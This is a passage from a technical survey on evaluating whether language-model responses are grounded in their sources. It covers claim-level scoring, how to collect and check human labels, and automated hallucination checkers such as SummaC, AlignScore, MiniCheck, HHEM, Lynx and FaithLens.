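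These weights depend on the kind of error, not on its consequences. The wrong month lowers the summary's score more than the invented side effects do, although those side effects could lead a doctor to think the drug is unsafe. Raising negative scores to 0 also hides differences among bad responses. A response with as many contradicted claims as supported ones scores 0, the same as one that contradicts the context throughout.

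An evaluator could instead weight each claim by its importance to the reader. Suppose claims about the drug's effects count three times as much as the others. The claims supported by the report then have a total weight of 7 (3 for the median stay and 1 for each of four other claims) out of 12, so the score is 7/12, or about 0.58. This is only slightly below the unweighted 0.625 because the correct claim about the hospital stay offsets much of the invented claim about side effects. Even if claims about the drug's effects counted ten times as much as the others, the score would be 14/26, or about 0.54. The reader of a medical summary seldom wants an important correct claim to offset an important error in this way.

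Counting serious errors separately solves this. Asgari and colleagues did this in their study of clinical notes, and their figures imply about 0.65 serious hallucinations per 100 sentences, a rate that correct details elsewhere in a note can't hide. For the trial summary, an evaluator might write "5 of 8 claims supported, 1 serious error". Raters will need examples of serious errors, preferably from people who know the consequences of a mistake.

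### Matching the scale to the use

A program that decides whether to show an answer to a user needs a pass/fail score. The strict rule is a good default for short answers in medicine or law. Nearly every long report would fail under that rule, so a limit on serious errors is more practical for them. Pass/fail scores also suit public benchmarks such as FACTS Grounding, as long as readers remember that longer responses are more likely to fail.

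A team comparing two versions of its own system will learn more from the fraction of supported claims, because the strict rule gives a response with five errors the same score as a response with one. The team should use the same splitter for both versions and publish the number of claims alongside the fraction. If the system cites its sources, weighted precision and recall show whether citations are wrong or missing.

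A list of failed claims or marked spans is more useful than any score for finding and fixing individual faults. A three-level rating of the whole response takes little enough effort to use as a quick check on a large volume of traffic, and every response rated below the top level can then be examined more closely. Five-level ratings are harder to justify. If an existing tool produces them, the evaluator should find out what each level means and set the pass mark accordingly. The pass mark on Microsoft's first scale should be 4, because a response with unsupported additions gets a 3.

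## Collecting human judgements

Automated graders are usually tested against human labels, so mistakes in the labels lead to wrong conclusions about the grader. Labels from a language model are cheaper, but they inflate the score of any grader that resembles that model. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers to questions about long contexts, with one set of labels from people and another from an LLM judge. They then added three examples to the judge's prompt and tested it again. Its accuracy was 93% against its own earlier labels, but only 74% against the human labels.

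### From written rule to final label

Raters need the written rule and its examples before they start, and a small pilot shows where the rule fails. Bao and colleagues discovered the problem with European sports terms in a pilot of only thirty summaries. Ding and colleagues also had their two annotators study standard examples and pass a quiz on difficult cases. A quiz for the trial report might include "In all, 401 patients completed the trial", which seems to follow from simple arithmetic but depends on an assumption.

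According to Ding and colleagues, finding the relevant part of the context takes raters the most time. Their annotation tool and the one for FaithBench both highlight text in the document that seems related to the sentence a rater selects. This helps, but a rater who reads only the highlighted text will miss any evidence the software didn't highlight. It is sensible to let raters pass a claim on the highlighted text alone, but make them look through the rest before failing one.

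At least two people should label each item independently. In *PremiseCheck* (2026), a paper on fact-checking peer reviews, for example, two annotators labelled 178 review comments in different random orders, without seeing GPT-5.5's labels, and discussed nothing until both had finished. The different orders matter because raters get tired, and with a shared order both would be tired for the same items. The two annotators disagreed on 38 comments (21%), and 21 of those disagreements involved the label "unclear".

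Raters should also record their reasons. VeriGray's annotators recorded the steps of their decision tree, and the software rejected any final label that conflicted with those steps. Written reasons also allow a later check. In *TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries, the annotators' kappas were only 0.42 and 0.34 on the two sets of dialogues. *TofuEval* then reviewed the annotators' explanations, with the names of the summarising models hidden, and removed labels that reported an error where there was none. This kind of review finds only false alarms, because annotators write no explanation for an error they miss.

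When raters disagree, a third reviewer can decide, the raters can discuss the item, or more people can vote on it. Discussion is good at correcting oversights, but the more confident rater may win whether or not they are right. Bao and colleagues therefore encouraged annotators to keep their judgements if they were sure of them. The evaluator should keep the labels from before any discussion and calculate agreement from those. Agreement after discussion mostly measures how well the raters settled their differences, and a new pair of raters applying the same rule might agree much less.

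### How much a second rater adds

Chen and colleagues trained 18 fluent English speakers in two rounds, with feedback on systematic mistakes. By the end, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but smaller than we would expect if the annotators made mistakes independently. With only two labels and independent raters who are each right 77% of the time, both would be right on 0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 59% of items and both wrong on 0.23 × 0.23 ≈ 5%, so a label they agreed on should be right in 59/(59 + 5) ≈ 92% of cases. TRIVIA+ has four labels, so two mistaken raters are less likely to agree, and the figure should be even higher. The annotators were probably making some of the same mistakes, and collecting more votes won't fix errors that almost everyone overlooks.

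To save effort, Chen and colleagues began with two annotators per item. If those two disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two labelled it. This adds work only where the first two annotators disagree, but it doesn't catch items on which both made the same mistake.

For the remaining two thirds of the data, they removed several weak annotators and had three people label everything. They identified the weak annotators with the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each annotator's error rate from the pattern of agreement, without using the right answers. The model could misclassify a careful annotator as weak if most of the others skim. Mixing in a few items with known answers would guard against that.

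### Crowd workers, trained assessors and specialists

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected labels for nearly 18,000 responses by six models for *RAGTruth*. They hired annotators through a professional vendor at $25 an hour and required a degree in English, communications or a related field. Two annotators independently marked the ungrounded spans in each response, and a third person reviewed the response if their marks differed considerably. Like VeriGray, *RAGTruth* has a separate mark for ungrounded additions that may be true.

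The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. About 43% of the responses contained a marked error. If each annotator flagged that share, they would agree by chance on 0.43² + 0.57² ≈ 51% of responses, so kappa is (0.918 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.83. This agreement is far higher than on most other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Vendor staff with relevant degrees | 91.8% agreement on responses, 78.8% on spans |
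| TRIVIA+ | 18 trained fluent speakers | 77% accuracy alone, 89% when two agreed |
| TofuEval | Experts | Kappa of 0.42 and 0.34 |
| FaithBench | 11 annotators, mostly hallucination specialists | Agreement as low as chance alone, alpha of 0.75 on the clear classes |

The effect of expertise is unknown because none of these projects gave the same items to different groups of people. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Niu and colleagues made the work easier by choosing everyday questions and keeping only three passages for each, while FaithBench's summaries are deliberately hard, so we can't conclude that vendor staff are better than specialists.

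The term "crowd worker" reveals little about a rater's training or pay. Ding and colleagues list RAGTruth as crowdsourced, although its annotators had degrees and were paid by the hour. An evaluator should ask how much training the raters had and whether their pay rewarded speed. Large crowds are most useful when the evaluator wants a range of readings, as with the ambiguous claims in AmbiFC.

Specialists are necessary when ordinary readers can't understand the context, as with a cardiology note or a tax ruling. But specialists also bring more outside knowledge, which they can mistake for support in the context. If a response says patients left a drug trial "because of side effects", a doctor who knows that this is the usual reason might mark the claim as supported without noticing that the trial report gives no reason. It is therefore most important for specialists to have a separate label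 for claims supported only by outside knowledge, and to be required to point to the words in the context that support a claim.

### People and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

Thakur and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of human and model judgements, at TREC 2024. It covered 45 submissions on 36 topics and produced about 11,000 human judgements. NIST trained the judges, who worked through one topic at a time. The judges and GPT-4o rated the same pairs of sentences and passages as full, partial or no support.

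On 22 topics, the judges assigned labels without seeing GPT-4o's. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it. The kappas in this table are calculated from the published percentages and label totals.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Human and GPT-4o labels match | 56% | 72% |
| Approximate kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
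| GPT-4o chose "full", human chose "none" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

When people labeled the pairs from scratch, most of their disagreement with GPT-4o was about partial support. People chose that label for 24.5% of the pairs and GPT-4o for 35.9%, but both chose it for only 11.9%. So exactly one of them chose it for (24.5 − 11.9) + (35.9 − 11.9) = 36.6% of the pairs, about five sixths of the 44% on which they disagreed. The most common conflict was GPT-4o choosing partial support where the person chose no support (15.1%).

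The 56% match rate is hard to interpret because each pair had only one human judge, so nobody knows how often two people would have matched. Rankings of the submissions were more stable. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was above 0.79 in both conditions. At 0.79, two rankings put about nine out of ten pairs of submissions in the same order, so many individual disagreements evidently cancel out over a whole submission. The next contest kept the sentence-by-sentence support check, and *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) lists Cohen's kappa among its measures of agreement with human judges.

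### Why 72% may be too high

The higher match rate in the second condition may reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. When both "partial" and "none" seem defensible, keeping GPT-4o's label takes no effort, while changing it requires a reason. Consistent with this explanation, total disagreement fell from 44% to 28%, but the cases where GPT-4o chose full support and the person chose none did not decrease. People seem to have accepted many of the doubtful labels while still changing those they saw as clearly wrong.

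The extra agreement may be a real improvement if surprising labels made judges reread passages they had skimmed. The 14 topics may also have been easier than the 22. An evaluator could separate these effects by having judges label the same items, with random assignment deciding who sees the model's labels. Including some deliberately wrong labels would show how often judges catch them. Until someone runs such a test, judgements from people who saw a model's label are poor evidence of that model's accuracy.

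### What disputed items can and cannot show

Thakur and colleagues also asked an independent rater to re-judge 537 pairs, about 15 from each topic, on which the first judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. When the first judge had not seen GPT-4o's label, the rater agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of pairs and with the first judge on 31%, and chose the third label on the remaining 18% or so. When the first judge had seen GPT-4o's label and deliberately rejected it, the rater still agreed with GPT-4o more often, on 52% of pairs compared with 37% for the first judge.

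This suggests that the official judges were often careless. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was right 51% of the time, or any other percentage, because the sample leaves out every pair on which the two agreed. Treat the independent rater as always correct, and let *a* be the unknown share of agreed labels that are right. From scratch, where they agreed on 56% of the pairs, overall accuracy would be roughly:

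- **GPT-4o:** 0.56*a* + 0.44 × 0.51 ≈ 0.56*a* + 0.22
- **First judges:** 0.56*a* + 0.44 × 0.31 ≈ 0.56*a* + 0.14

If every agreed label is right (*a* = 1), GPT-4o's accuracy is 78% and the judges' is 70%. If a fifth of the agreed labels are wrong (*a* = 0.8), the accuracies fall to 67% and 58%. The disputed items can therefore be used to estimate the gap, about nine points, but not either accuracy, and even the gap depends on one person's judgement. The kappas from this sample (0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the first judges) are also lower than they would be on ordinary pairs, because the rater could never agree with both on a disputed item.

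*DeepFact* (2026), which presents a grader for claims in long research reports, reports a similar but more lopsided result. Experts re-labelled 30 claims on which the grader disagreed with an existing dataset. Without seeing the earlier labels, they sided with the grader on 28. This is good evidence that the dataset contains errors, but to measure the grader's accuracy, the evaluator also needs to re-label a random sample of the claims on which the grader and the dataset agreed.

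### One label for a whole summary

The TREC judges considered one sentence at a time, but many benchmarks have only one human label for each summary. Researchers usually assume that the rater applied the strict rule. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that people often pass a summary if most of it is right. If the trial summary's only fault were the invented reason for the withdrawals, its four sentences would score 1, 1, 1 and 0. The summary would fail the strict rule because its minimum score is 0, but its mean score is 0.75, so a rater going by overall impression might pass it.

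To test this, they had five open-weight language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judge every sentence in four benchmarks. They then checked whether the minimum or the mean of each summary's sentence labels correlated better with the human label. If people apply the strict rule and the models judge sentences well, the minimum should correlate better.

The mean did better for all five models on two of the benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. Zhang and colleagues then looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a problem. They reviewed up to 25 of these per benchmark, checking the sentences that every model had flagged.

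| Benchmark | Models for which the mean won | Share of "faithful" summaries that all five models flagged | Flagged sentences that really were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The correlations depend heavily on the models' accuracy, because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but moves the mean only slightly. A model that wrongly flags 10% of good sentences would pass a flawless eight-sentence summary only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. To check for this problem, Zhang and colleagues calculated how many errors the test could tolerate, labelled 492 sentences by hand, and found that every model was within the limit. But their calculation assumes that a model's mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, which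 may not be true of real models.

The two benchmarks with the clearest results also have problems. In AggreFact-Other, more than half of the sentences checked by hand were fragments, leaving only 28 usable ones. Only summaries that mix good and bad sentences can distinguish the two rules, and these make up 4% of the sample according to the hand labels but 47% of the benchmark according to the models. HaluEval is an odd choice for studying human raters because its labels seem to record how each summary was produced, not what a reader thought of it. Chen and colleagues describe its hallucinations as ones that a model wrote on instruction, and Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator.

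The review of individual sentences is more convincing, since 61 of the 78 flagged sentences turned out to be unfaithful. The reviewers didn't see the models' labels, but they were asked to label only the flagged sentences, so they could tell which ones the models had marked as unfaithful. Mixing in some unflagged sentences would have prevented this.

A follow-up used sentences that people had labelled individually and a model had split into smaller claims. The mean again beat the minimum for all five models on both datasets. Some of the errors that people had missed were tiny, such as a reference to Resolution 20-0386 when the source had 21-0386. But when Zhang and colleagues checked 20 sentences that people had accepted and all five models had flagged, only nine contained a real error, so false alarms may explain part of the mean's advantage.

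This does not prove that raters are averaging, because someone who applies the strict rule but misses an error gives the same label as someone who notices the error and forgives it. Labelling each sentence or claim separately helps in either case.

### Errors in published labels

Labels collected one claim at a time contain errors too. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for them in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, each consisting of a document, a statement and a label. Checking everything by hand would have taken too long, so they narrowed the examples down in three steps:

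1. Four language models judged each statement and explained their reasoning. About 40% of the examples had at least one model that disagreed with the published label.
2. Three LLM judges assessed the reasoning behind each disagreement for completeness, logic and faithfulness. Only examples that satisfied all three went forward, which left 344.
3. Two of the paper's authors examined each of these, at about four minutes per example. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the example was debatable.

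Two reviewers concluded that 117 of the labels were wrong, 159 examples were ambiguous, and the model was wrong on the other 68. They initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, and they corrected some of their own mistakes in a second round. The most common cause of ambiguity was incomplete or indirect information in the document (38%), followed by wording with more than one meaning (30%) and reliance on outside knowledge (20%).

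Wrong and ambiguous examples made up about 16% of the total, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original benchmarks. They had already filtered out many unclear statements and balanced the labels. They also didn't inspect the other 1,405 examples, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four models agreed with.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of graders. The scores are macro F1. MiniCheck is a small model trained specifically for this task.

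| Grader | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

The method may account for part of this change. An example could be corrected or removed only if a general language model's judgement differed from its label, so the cleaning tended to help graders whose judgements resemble those of such models. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking for this reason, but closely related models remained, such as o1, from the same company as two of the four. The effect is clear on the ambiguous examples, where o1 scored only 9.4, far worse than guessing, because the search had picked examples on which similar models' judgements contradicted the label.

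The reviewers also read a model's reasoning before deciding, which could have anchored their judgements. Labelling the 344 examples from scratch, along with a random sample of the rest, would have been a fairer test. Even so, the most important finding for an evaluator probably holds. MiniCheck led o1 by less than one point, and that gap is too small to trust when so many labels are doubtful.

### Skimming, memory and fluent prose

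People who skim the context can miss evidence and mark a supported claim as unsupported. At TREC, one answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave both ages, but the judge chose No Support. Seo and colleagues corrected 117 wrong labels, and their counts imply that most of these had also marked a supported statement as unsupported. People who skim the response can instead miss errors and pass a flawed summary, as in the examples that Zhang and colleagues found.

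Highlighting, along with requiring annotators to search the whole context, makes them less likely to fail a supported claim. Labelling each claim separately makes them less likely to pass an unsupported one. Shorter contexts reduce both mistakes, where the task allows them.

Another TREC judge chose Full Support for a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup, although the cited passage didn't support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes relied on what they already knew about a topic. Judging many answers on the same topic may have encouraged this, because a judge who has read dozens of answers about Swift's relationships will find it hard to remember which passage contained which fact. Mixing the topics would help, but judges would have to reread more. Having raters mark the exact words that support each claim would address the problem more directly,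 since a rater who is relying on memory will find nothing in the passage to mark.

Fluent prose makes errors hard to see. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a response recommends scheduling a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Both numbers are in the source, but they give the range for good pictures, and the range for the best ones is 24 to 30 weeks. The TREC prompt included a warning to GPT-4o that fluent responses may contain slight inaccuracies, and human raters could get the same warning. Splitting the sentence into separate claims probably works better, because "the best pictures are between 20 and 32 weeks" is easy to compare with the source.

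At four minutes per claim, two raters would need about 133 hours in total to label 1,000 claims, which would cost roughly $3,300 at RAGTruth's hourly rate. Long contexts or a third reviewer would increase the cost. If the budget is too small, labelling 300 claims carefully is better than rushing through 1,000, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes that most raters make.

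## Trained checkers

Labelling by hand is too slow for everyday grading, so most grading has to be automatic. The cheapest graders that work reasonably well are trained checkers, which are models trained to classify whether a text supports a claim. Most descend from entailment classifiers, which take two texts and output the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. To grade groundedness, an evaluator enters the context as the first text and a claim as the second, and uses the entailment probability as the score. Contradicted and invented claims should both score low. However, researchers trained these classifiers mostly on pairs of single sentences, while a context can run to many pages.

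### Word overlap and question answering

Older metrics count the words that a response shares with its source, so they can score a false claim higher than a true one. For a trial that ended in June, the false claim "The trial ended in July 2025" shares four of its six words with the trial report (67%), while the true claim "The study finished in June" shares three of its five (60%). Negation is just as hard to detect, because adding "not" to a long sentence changes only one word.

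Trautmann and colleagues tested two methods of this kind on legal answers, half of which GPT-4o had altered in small details. One method counted shared strings of 21 characters, and the other measured how similar sentences were in overall meaning. Their accuracies were 50.9% and 49.7%, about the same as guessing.

Question-answering metrics are designed to detect factual differences between a response and its source. A program picks a phrase from the response, generates a question that the phrase answers, answers the question from the source, and compares the two answers. Suppose the response says a drug trial ended in July 2025, but the source says June. If the program picks "July 2025" and asks when the trial ended, the answers differ and the error is detected. But if it picks "the trial" and asks what ended in July 2025, a weak question-answering model may well reply "the trial", and the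 answers match. The metric can miss a false claim that the drug did not shorten hospital stays in the same way, if the question is "What did the drug not shorten?"

These metrics are also slow. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) found in *SummaC* that QuestEval, the best of them, processed 23 documents a minute. Their own entailment method processed more than 430 and was also more accurate.

### SummaC's matrix of sentence pairs

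Laban and colleagues found that text length was a large part of the problem. In one example, a classifier given a whole document and a three-sentence summary produced an entailment probability of 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. When the same classifier compared each summary sentence with each document sentence, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which made the unsupported sentence obvious.

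SummaC therefore scores every pair. Let Eᵢⱼ be the probability that document sentence i entails response sentence j, and let N be the number of response sentences. The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest value for each response sentence and averages them:

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

For the trial summary, the matrix might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
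|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The trial ran at three hospitals…" | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| "Median hospital stay was 6 days…" | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| "Eleven patients withdrew." | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| **Highest value** | **0.97** | **0.94** | **0.05** | **0.21** |

The score is (0.97 + 0.94 + 0.05 + 0.21)/4 ≈ 0.54. The bottom row is more useful than the score because it shows which two sentences need attention.

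Now suppose the summary contained "Of the 412 adults enrolled, eleven withdrew". The report fully supports this, but it gives the number enrolled in its first sentence and the number of withdrawals in its third. Neither sentence entails the claim alone, so the values in the column might be 0.10, 0.00 and 0.15, and the claim fails because the highest is only 0.15. Laban and colleagues recognised this weakness and tried dividing documents into blocks of two neighbouring sentences. Balanced accuracy barely changed (74.7% instead of 74.4%), and such blocks wouldn't help here because the two sentences aren't neighbours.

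Keeping only the highest value has the opposite fault in long documents. If each of 50 irrelevant sentences has a 1% chance of getting a high score by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%, assuming the mistakes are independent. A second version of SummaC instead uses the whole column, counting how many scores fall into each of 50 narrow ranges and applying learned weights to the counts. This raised balanced accuracy on six sets of news summaries from 72.1% to 74.4%.

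AlignScore, a 2023 checker, keeps SummaC's procedure but splits the document into chunks of about 350 words, each ending at a sentence boundary. The whole trial report fits into one chunk, so the model receives both numbers together. The claim would still fail if the report were long and the numbers were on different pages. AlignScore's training data also covers more than entailment, with 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including question answering and fact verification.

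### How MiniCheck learns to combine facts

A longer chunk gives the model the evidence, but the model still has to combine it. *MiniCheck* trains the model to do this using artificial examples built in two ways.

The first way starts with about 400 claims from Wikipedia. One is that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
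2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. For the capacity, one sentence might say that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and the other that renovations doubled its capacity.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences. If the renovations are missing, nothing supports the figure of 3,000, although the rest of the claim still holds.
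5. A program recombines the facts into shorter claims and labels each one against each document.

The same claim therefore appears with a document that supports it and with a similar one that doesn't. A model can't learn the right label from the wording of the claim, or from finding most of its facts in the document. Step 4 needs careful checking, because 53% of the documents missing a sentence still supported the claim and had to be thrown out.

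The second way starts from real news articles, to make the documents more natural. GPT-4 summarises each third of an article in one sentence. A program then deletes the article's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary are no longer supported. GPT-4 also checks each summary against the other two thirds, which may support it indirectly.

Together the two methods produced 14,000 examples, and *MiniCheck* added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset. Three of the paper's authors checked 80 of the artificial labels and found about a fifth wrong. Further training on the 14,000 examples still raised AlignScore's model from 70.4% to 72.7% balanced accuracy on ten datasets, even though it had already been trained on 4.7 million examples.

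The best MiniCheck model had 770 million parameters and reached 74.7% on those datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 74.1% for Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest models in early 2024. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. The $0.24 covers 18 minutes on one graphics processor at the paper's rate of $0.80 an hour.

MiniCheck's method assumes that one document is enough to verify each claim, and the model processes long documents in chunks of about 500 words. It was trained only on English data, and it outputs a score without an explanation.

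### HHEM, Lynx and Granite Guardian

Companies that sell retrieval systems or evaluation tools have released their own checkers. Vectara's HHEM takes a source text and a response and returns a score from 0 to 1. The card for its first version, Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, describes training on entailment data and then on three datasets labelled for factual consistency. In one of the card's examples, the source text is "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny", and the claim that Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg scores close to 0, although it uses the same words.

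In another example on the card, the source describes a man who walks into a bar and buys a drink, and the claim is "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub". The claim scores 0.61, which passes the suggested threshold of 0.5. But the man may have bought a lemonade, or bought the drink for someone else. The model seems to have learned the softer kind of entailment, in which a likely guess counts as support.

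The first version accepted at most 512 tokens, or word pieces, for the source and response combined. Its open successor, HHEM-2.1-Open, accepts longer texts and is small enough to run on a laptop. Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)* lists it at about 110 million parameters, and a later card for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model* reports a run time of about 1.5 seconds for 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor.

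Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares this open model with HHEM-2.3, the version the company sells. On news summaries from RAGTruth, the open model caught at most 37.7% of the hallucinated responses, and the commercial one at least 75.8%. Vectara has an obvious interest in this result, but the poor figures are for its own free product and are worth taking seriously for anyone who uses it. The company attributes the open model's weakness to long contexts, which explains only some of the results. With longer sources, the open model's balanced accuracy fell from 71.6% to 62.6% on interviews but rose from 63.4% to 78.6% on council meetings.

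Lynx, from Patronus AI, is a fine-tuned Llama 3 language model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. It takes a question, a document and an answer, writes out its reasoning and ends with PASS or FAIL for the whole answer. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) reproduces its prompt, under which an answer fails if it contradicts the document or adds information that the document doesn't contain. Lynx's training data includes labelled answers to medical and financial questions and to questions from DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic.

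In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter Lynx on six datasets. It caught 82.9% of the hallucinated answers but wrongly flagged 17.3% of the faithful ones. The false alarm rate ranged from 4.2% on questions about Covid to 45.0% on DROP, and was 36.2% on financial questions, even though Lynx's training data included all three kinds of question.

Lynx had an accuracy of only 50.3% on the legal answers, but that may understate how well it judges them. Trautmann and colleagues also report a precision of 79.2% and an F1 score of 0.597, a combination that is hard to explain if Lynx returned a verdict every time. It probably gave no usable verdict on more than a third of the answers. Evaluators should count these failures separately, because a stricter output format can fix them and more training data may not.

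IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 also has 8 billion parameters. According to *HalluGuard*, the model answers yes or no to whether a response contains a hallucination, and the user can choose whether it reasons first.

### Checkers that mark spans

All these checkers label a claim or a response as a whole. A span-marking checker such as LettuceDetect labels each token of the response as supported or unsupported, and a program joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into a span. In sentence 4 of the trial summary, it should mark "because of side effects" and leave "Eleven patients withdrew" unmarked. Training such a model requires responses in which people have marked the exact unsupported words, as in RAGTruth.

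The advantage is that one pass over the context and response detects and locates the error. MiniCheck can locate an error within a sentence only if the evaluator first splits the sentence into claims, which multiplies the number of checks.

### Checkers that reason before answering

Several newer checkers write out their reasoning before they give a label. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that takes a document and a claim and produces its reasoning, a short explanation for the user, and a label.

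The large model DeepSeek-V3.2 generated reasoning and an explanation for each of 52,000 public examples. Filtering then removed examples if DeepSeek's label was wrong, if the explanation didn't make a small model more confident of the right label, or if the example didn't help that model with a varied set of other cases. The checker was trained on the roughly 28,000 that remained, then on further claims, where each response received one point for a correct label, one for correct formatting, and one for an explanation that led an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to the correct label.

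This last reward favours useful explanations without the need to pay people to rate them. However, an explanation can persuade another model without giving the real reason for the checker's verdict.

On twelve datasets, FaithLens had an average macro F1 of 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for a newer MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters. The gap between FaithLens and GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Seo and colleagues had also cleaned the datasets with the help of large language models, which may favour a checker that learned from one. Still, this training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 56.3 to 86.4.

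| Checker | Parameters | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | Score from 0 to 1 | 4.7 million examples from seven tasks |
| MiniCheck (2024) | 770 million | Score from 0 to 1 | 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them artificial |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | About 110 million | Score from 0 to 1 | Not compared here; the first version used entailment and factual-consistency data |
| Lynx | 8 or 70 billion | Reasoning, then PASS or FAIL | Labelled answers to questions about documents |
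| FaithLens | 8 billion | Reasoning, explanation and label | 28,000 filtered examples, then practice with rewards |

Reasoning takes extra computing time and can also make false alarms harder to filter out. Chegini and colleagues stopped models partway through their reasoning and measured the probability of each label. In cases that ended in a false alarm, the probability of the wrong label climbed steadily as the reasoning went on. In one example from a related task, detecting unsafe text, it rose from 9% to 99%. By the end, the model gives its wrong labels as high a probability as its correct ones, so raising the threshold can't separate them.

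This matters when false alarms are a serious problem. With reasoning on, and a threshold strict enough to fail only 1% of faithful answers, Lynx caught 35.4% of hallucinated ones instead of 82.9%. Models usually did better at this strict setting without reasoning, though they were less accurate overall. Averaging the scores from both modes worked well. On the Covid questions, a general reasoning model caught 26.6% of hallucinations without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning, and 79.2% when the two scores were averaged.

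### Token probabilities and internal activations

The scores in these experiments come from token probabilities. Before a model writes PASS or FAIL, it calculates a probability for each possible next token, so a program can supply the beginning of the verdict and read the probabilities of those two words. If PASS has a probability of 0.60 and FAIL 0.20, the support score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Evaluators can do this with any checker they run themselves, but a company that offers a model over the internet may not reveal the probabilities. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute. When Chegini and colleagues tried this on unsafe text, the stated numbers were often too coarse for setting a strict threshold.

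Other methods examine the model that wrote the response. The simplest uses the probability the model gave to each word it wrote, on the theory that invented details get lower probabilities. Another method uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and predicts whether a statement is correct.

An outside evaluator often has only the finished response and perhaps the context. Reading activations requires the model's weights and the exact prompt. Training a probe also requires labelled examples from that model, and must be repeated for each new model. The evaluator could run the response through a different, open model, but this would only measure how probable the words are under that model.

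Even with full access, these signals measure the model's confidence, which can be high for a claim the context doesn't support. In Cao and Wang's example, the summariser was confident about the footballer's first name, "Wayne", which was correct but missing from the article. Low confidence can still help find doubtful claims.

SelfCheckGPT asks the model the same question several times and looks for contradictions between the answers, so it doesn't need access to the model's weights. It was 66.7% accurate on the legal answers, better than the small checkers. But it took about 20 seconds per response, and it misses unsupported claims that the model repeats every time.

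### From a score to a label

To get a label, the evaluator picks a threshold and counts claims that score above it as supported. The suggested threshold for most checkers is 0.5, but that may not be the right place to divide supported claims from unsupported ones.

Suppose a checker gives supported claims in news stories scores from 0.80 to 0.95 and unsupported ones scores from 0.10 to 0.30. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups. In clinical notes, unfamiliar abbreviations might lower the scores to between 0.35 and 0.60 for supported claims and between 0.05 and 0.20 for unsupported ones. The checker still ranks every supported claim above every unsupported one, but a threshold of 0.5 now rejects many supported claims, while a threshold of 0.28 would separate the groups correctly.

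Real checkers have this problem even within news. On one set of news summaries, AlignScore's balanced accuracy was 52.4% with a threshold of 0.5 and 62.6% with a threshold chosen on similar summaries. One likely reason is that AlignScore averages over sentences, so a summary with one invented sentence can still pass. HHEM-2.1-Open had a median score of at least 0.643 for hallucinated news summaries, so more than half of them passed.

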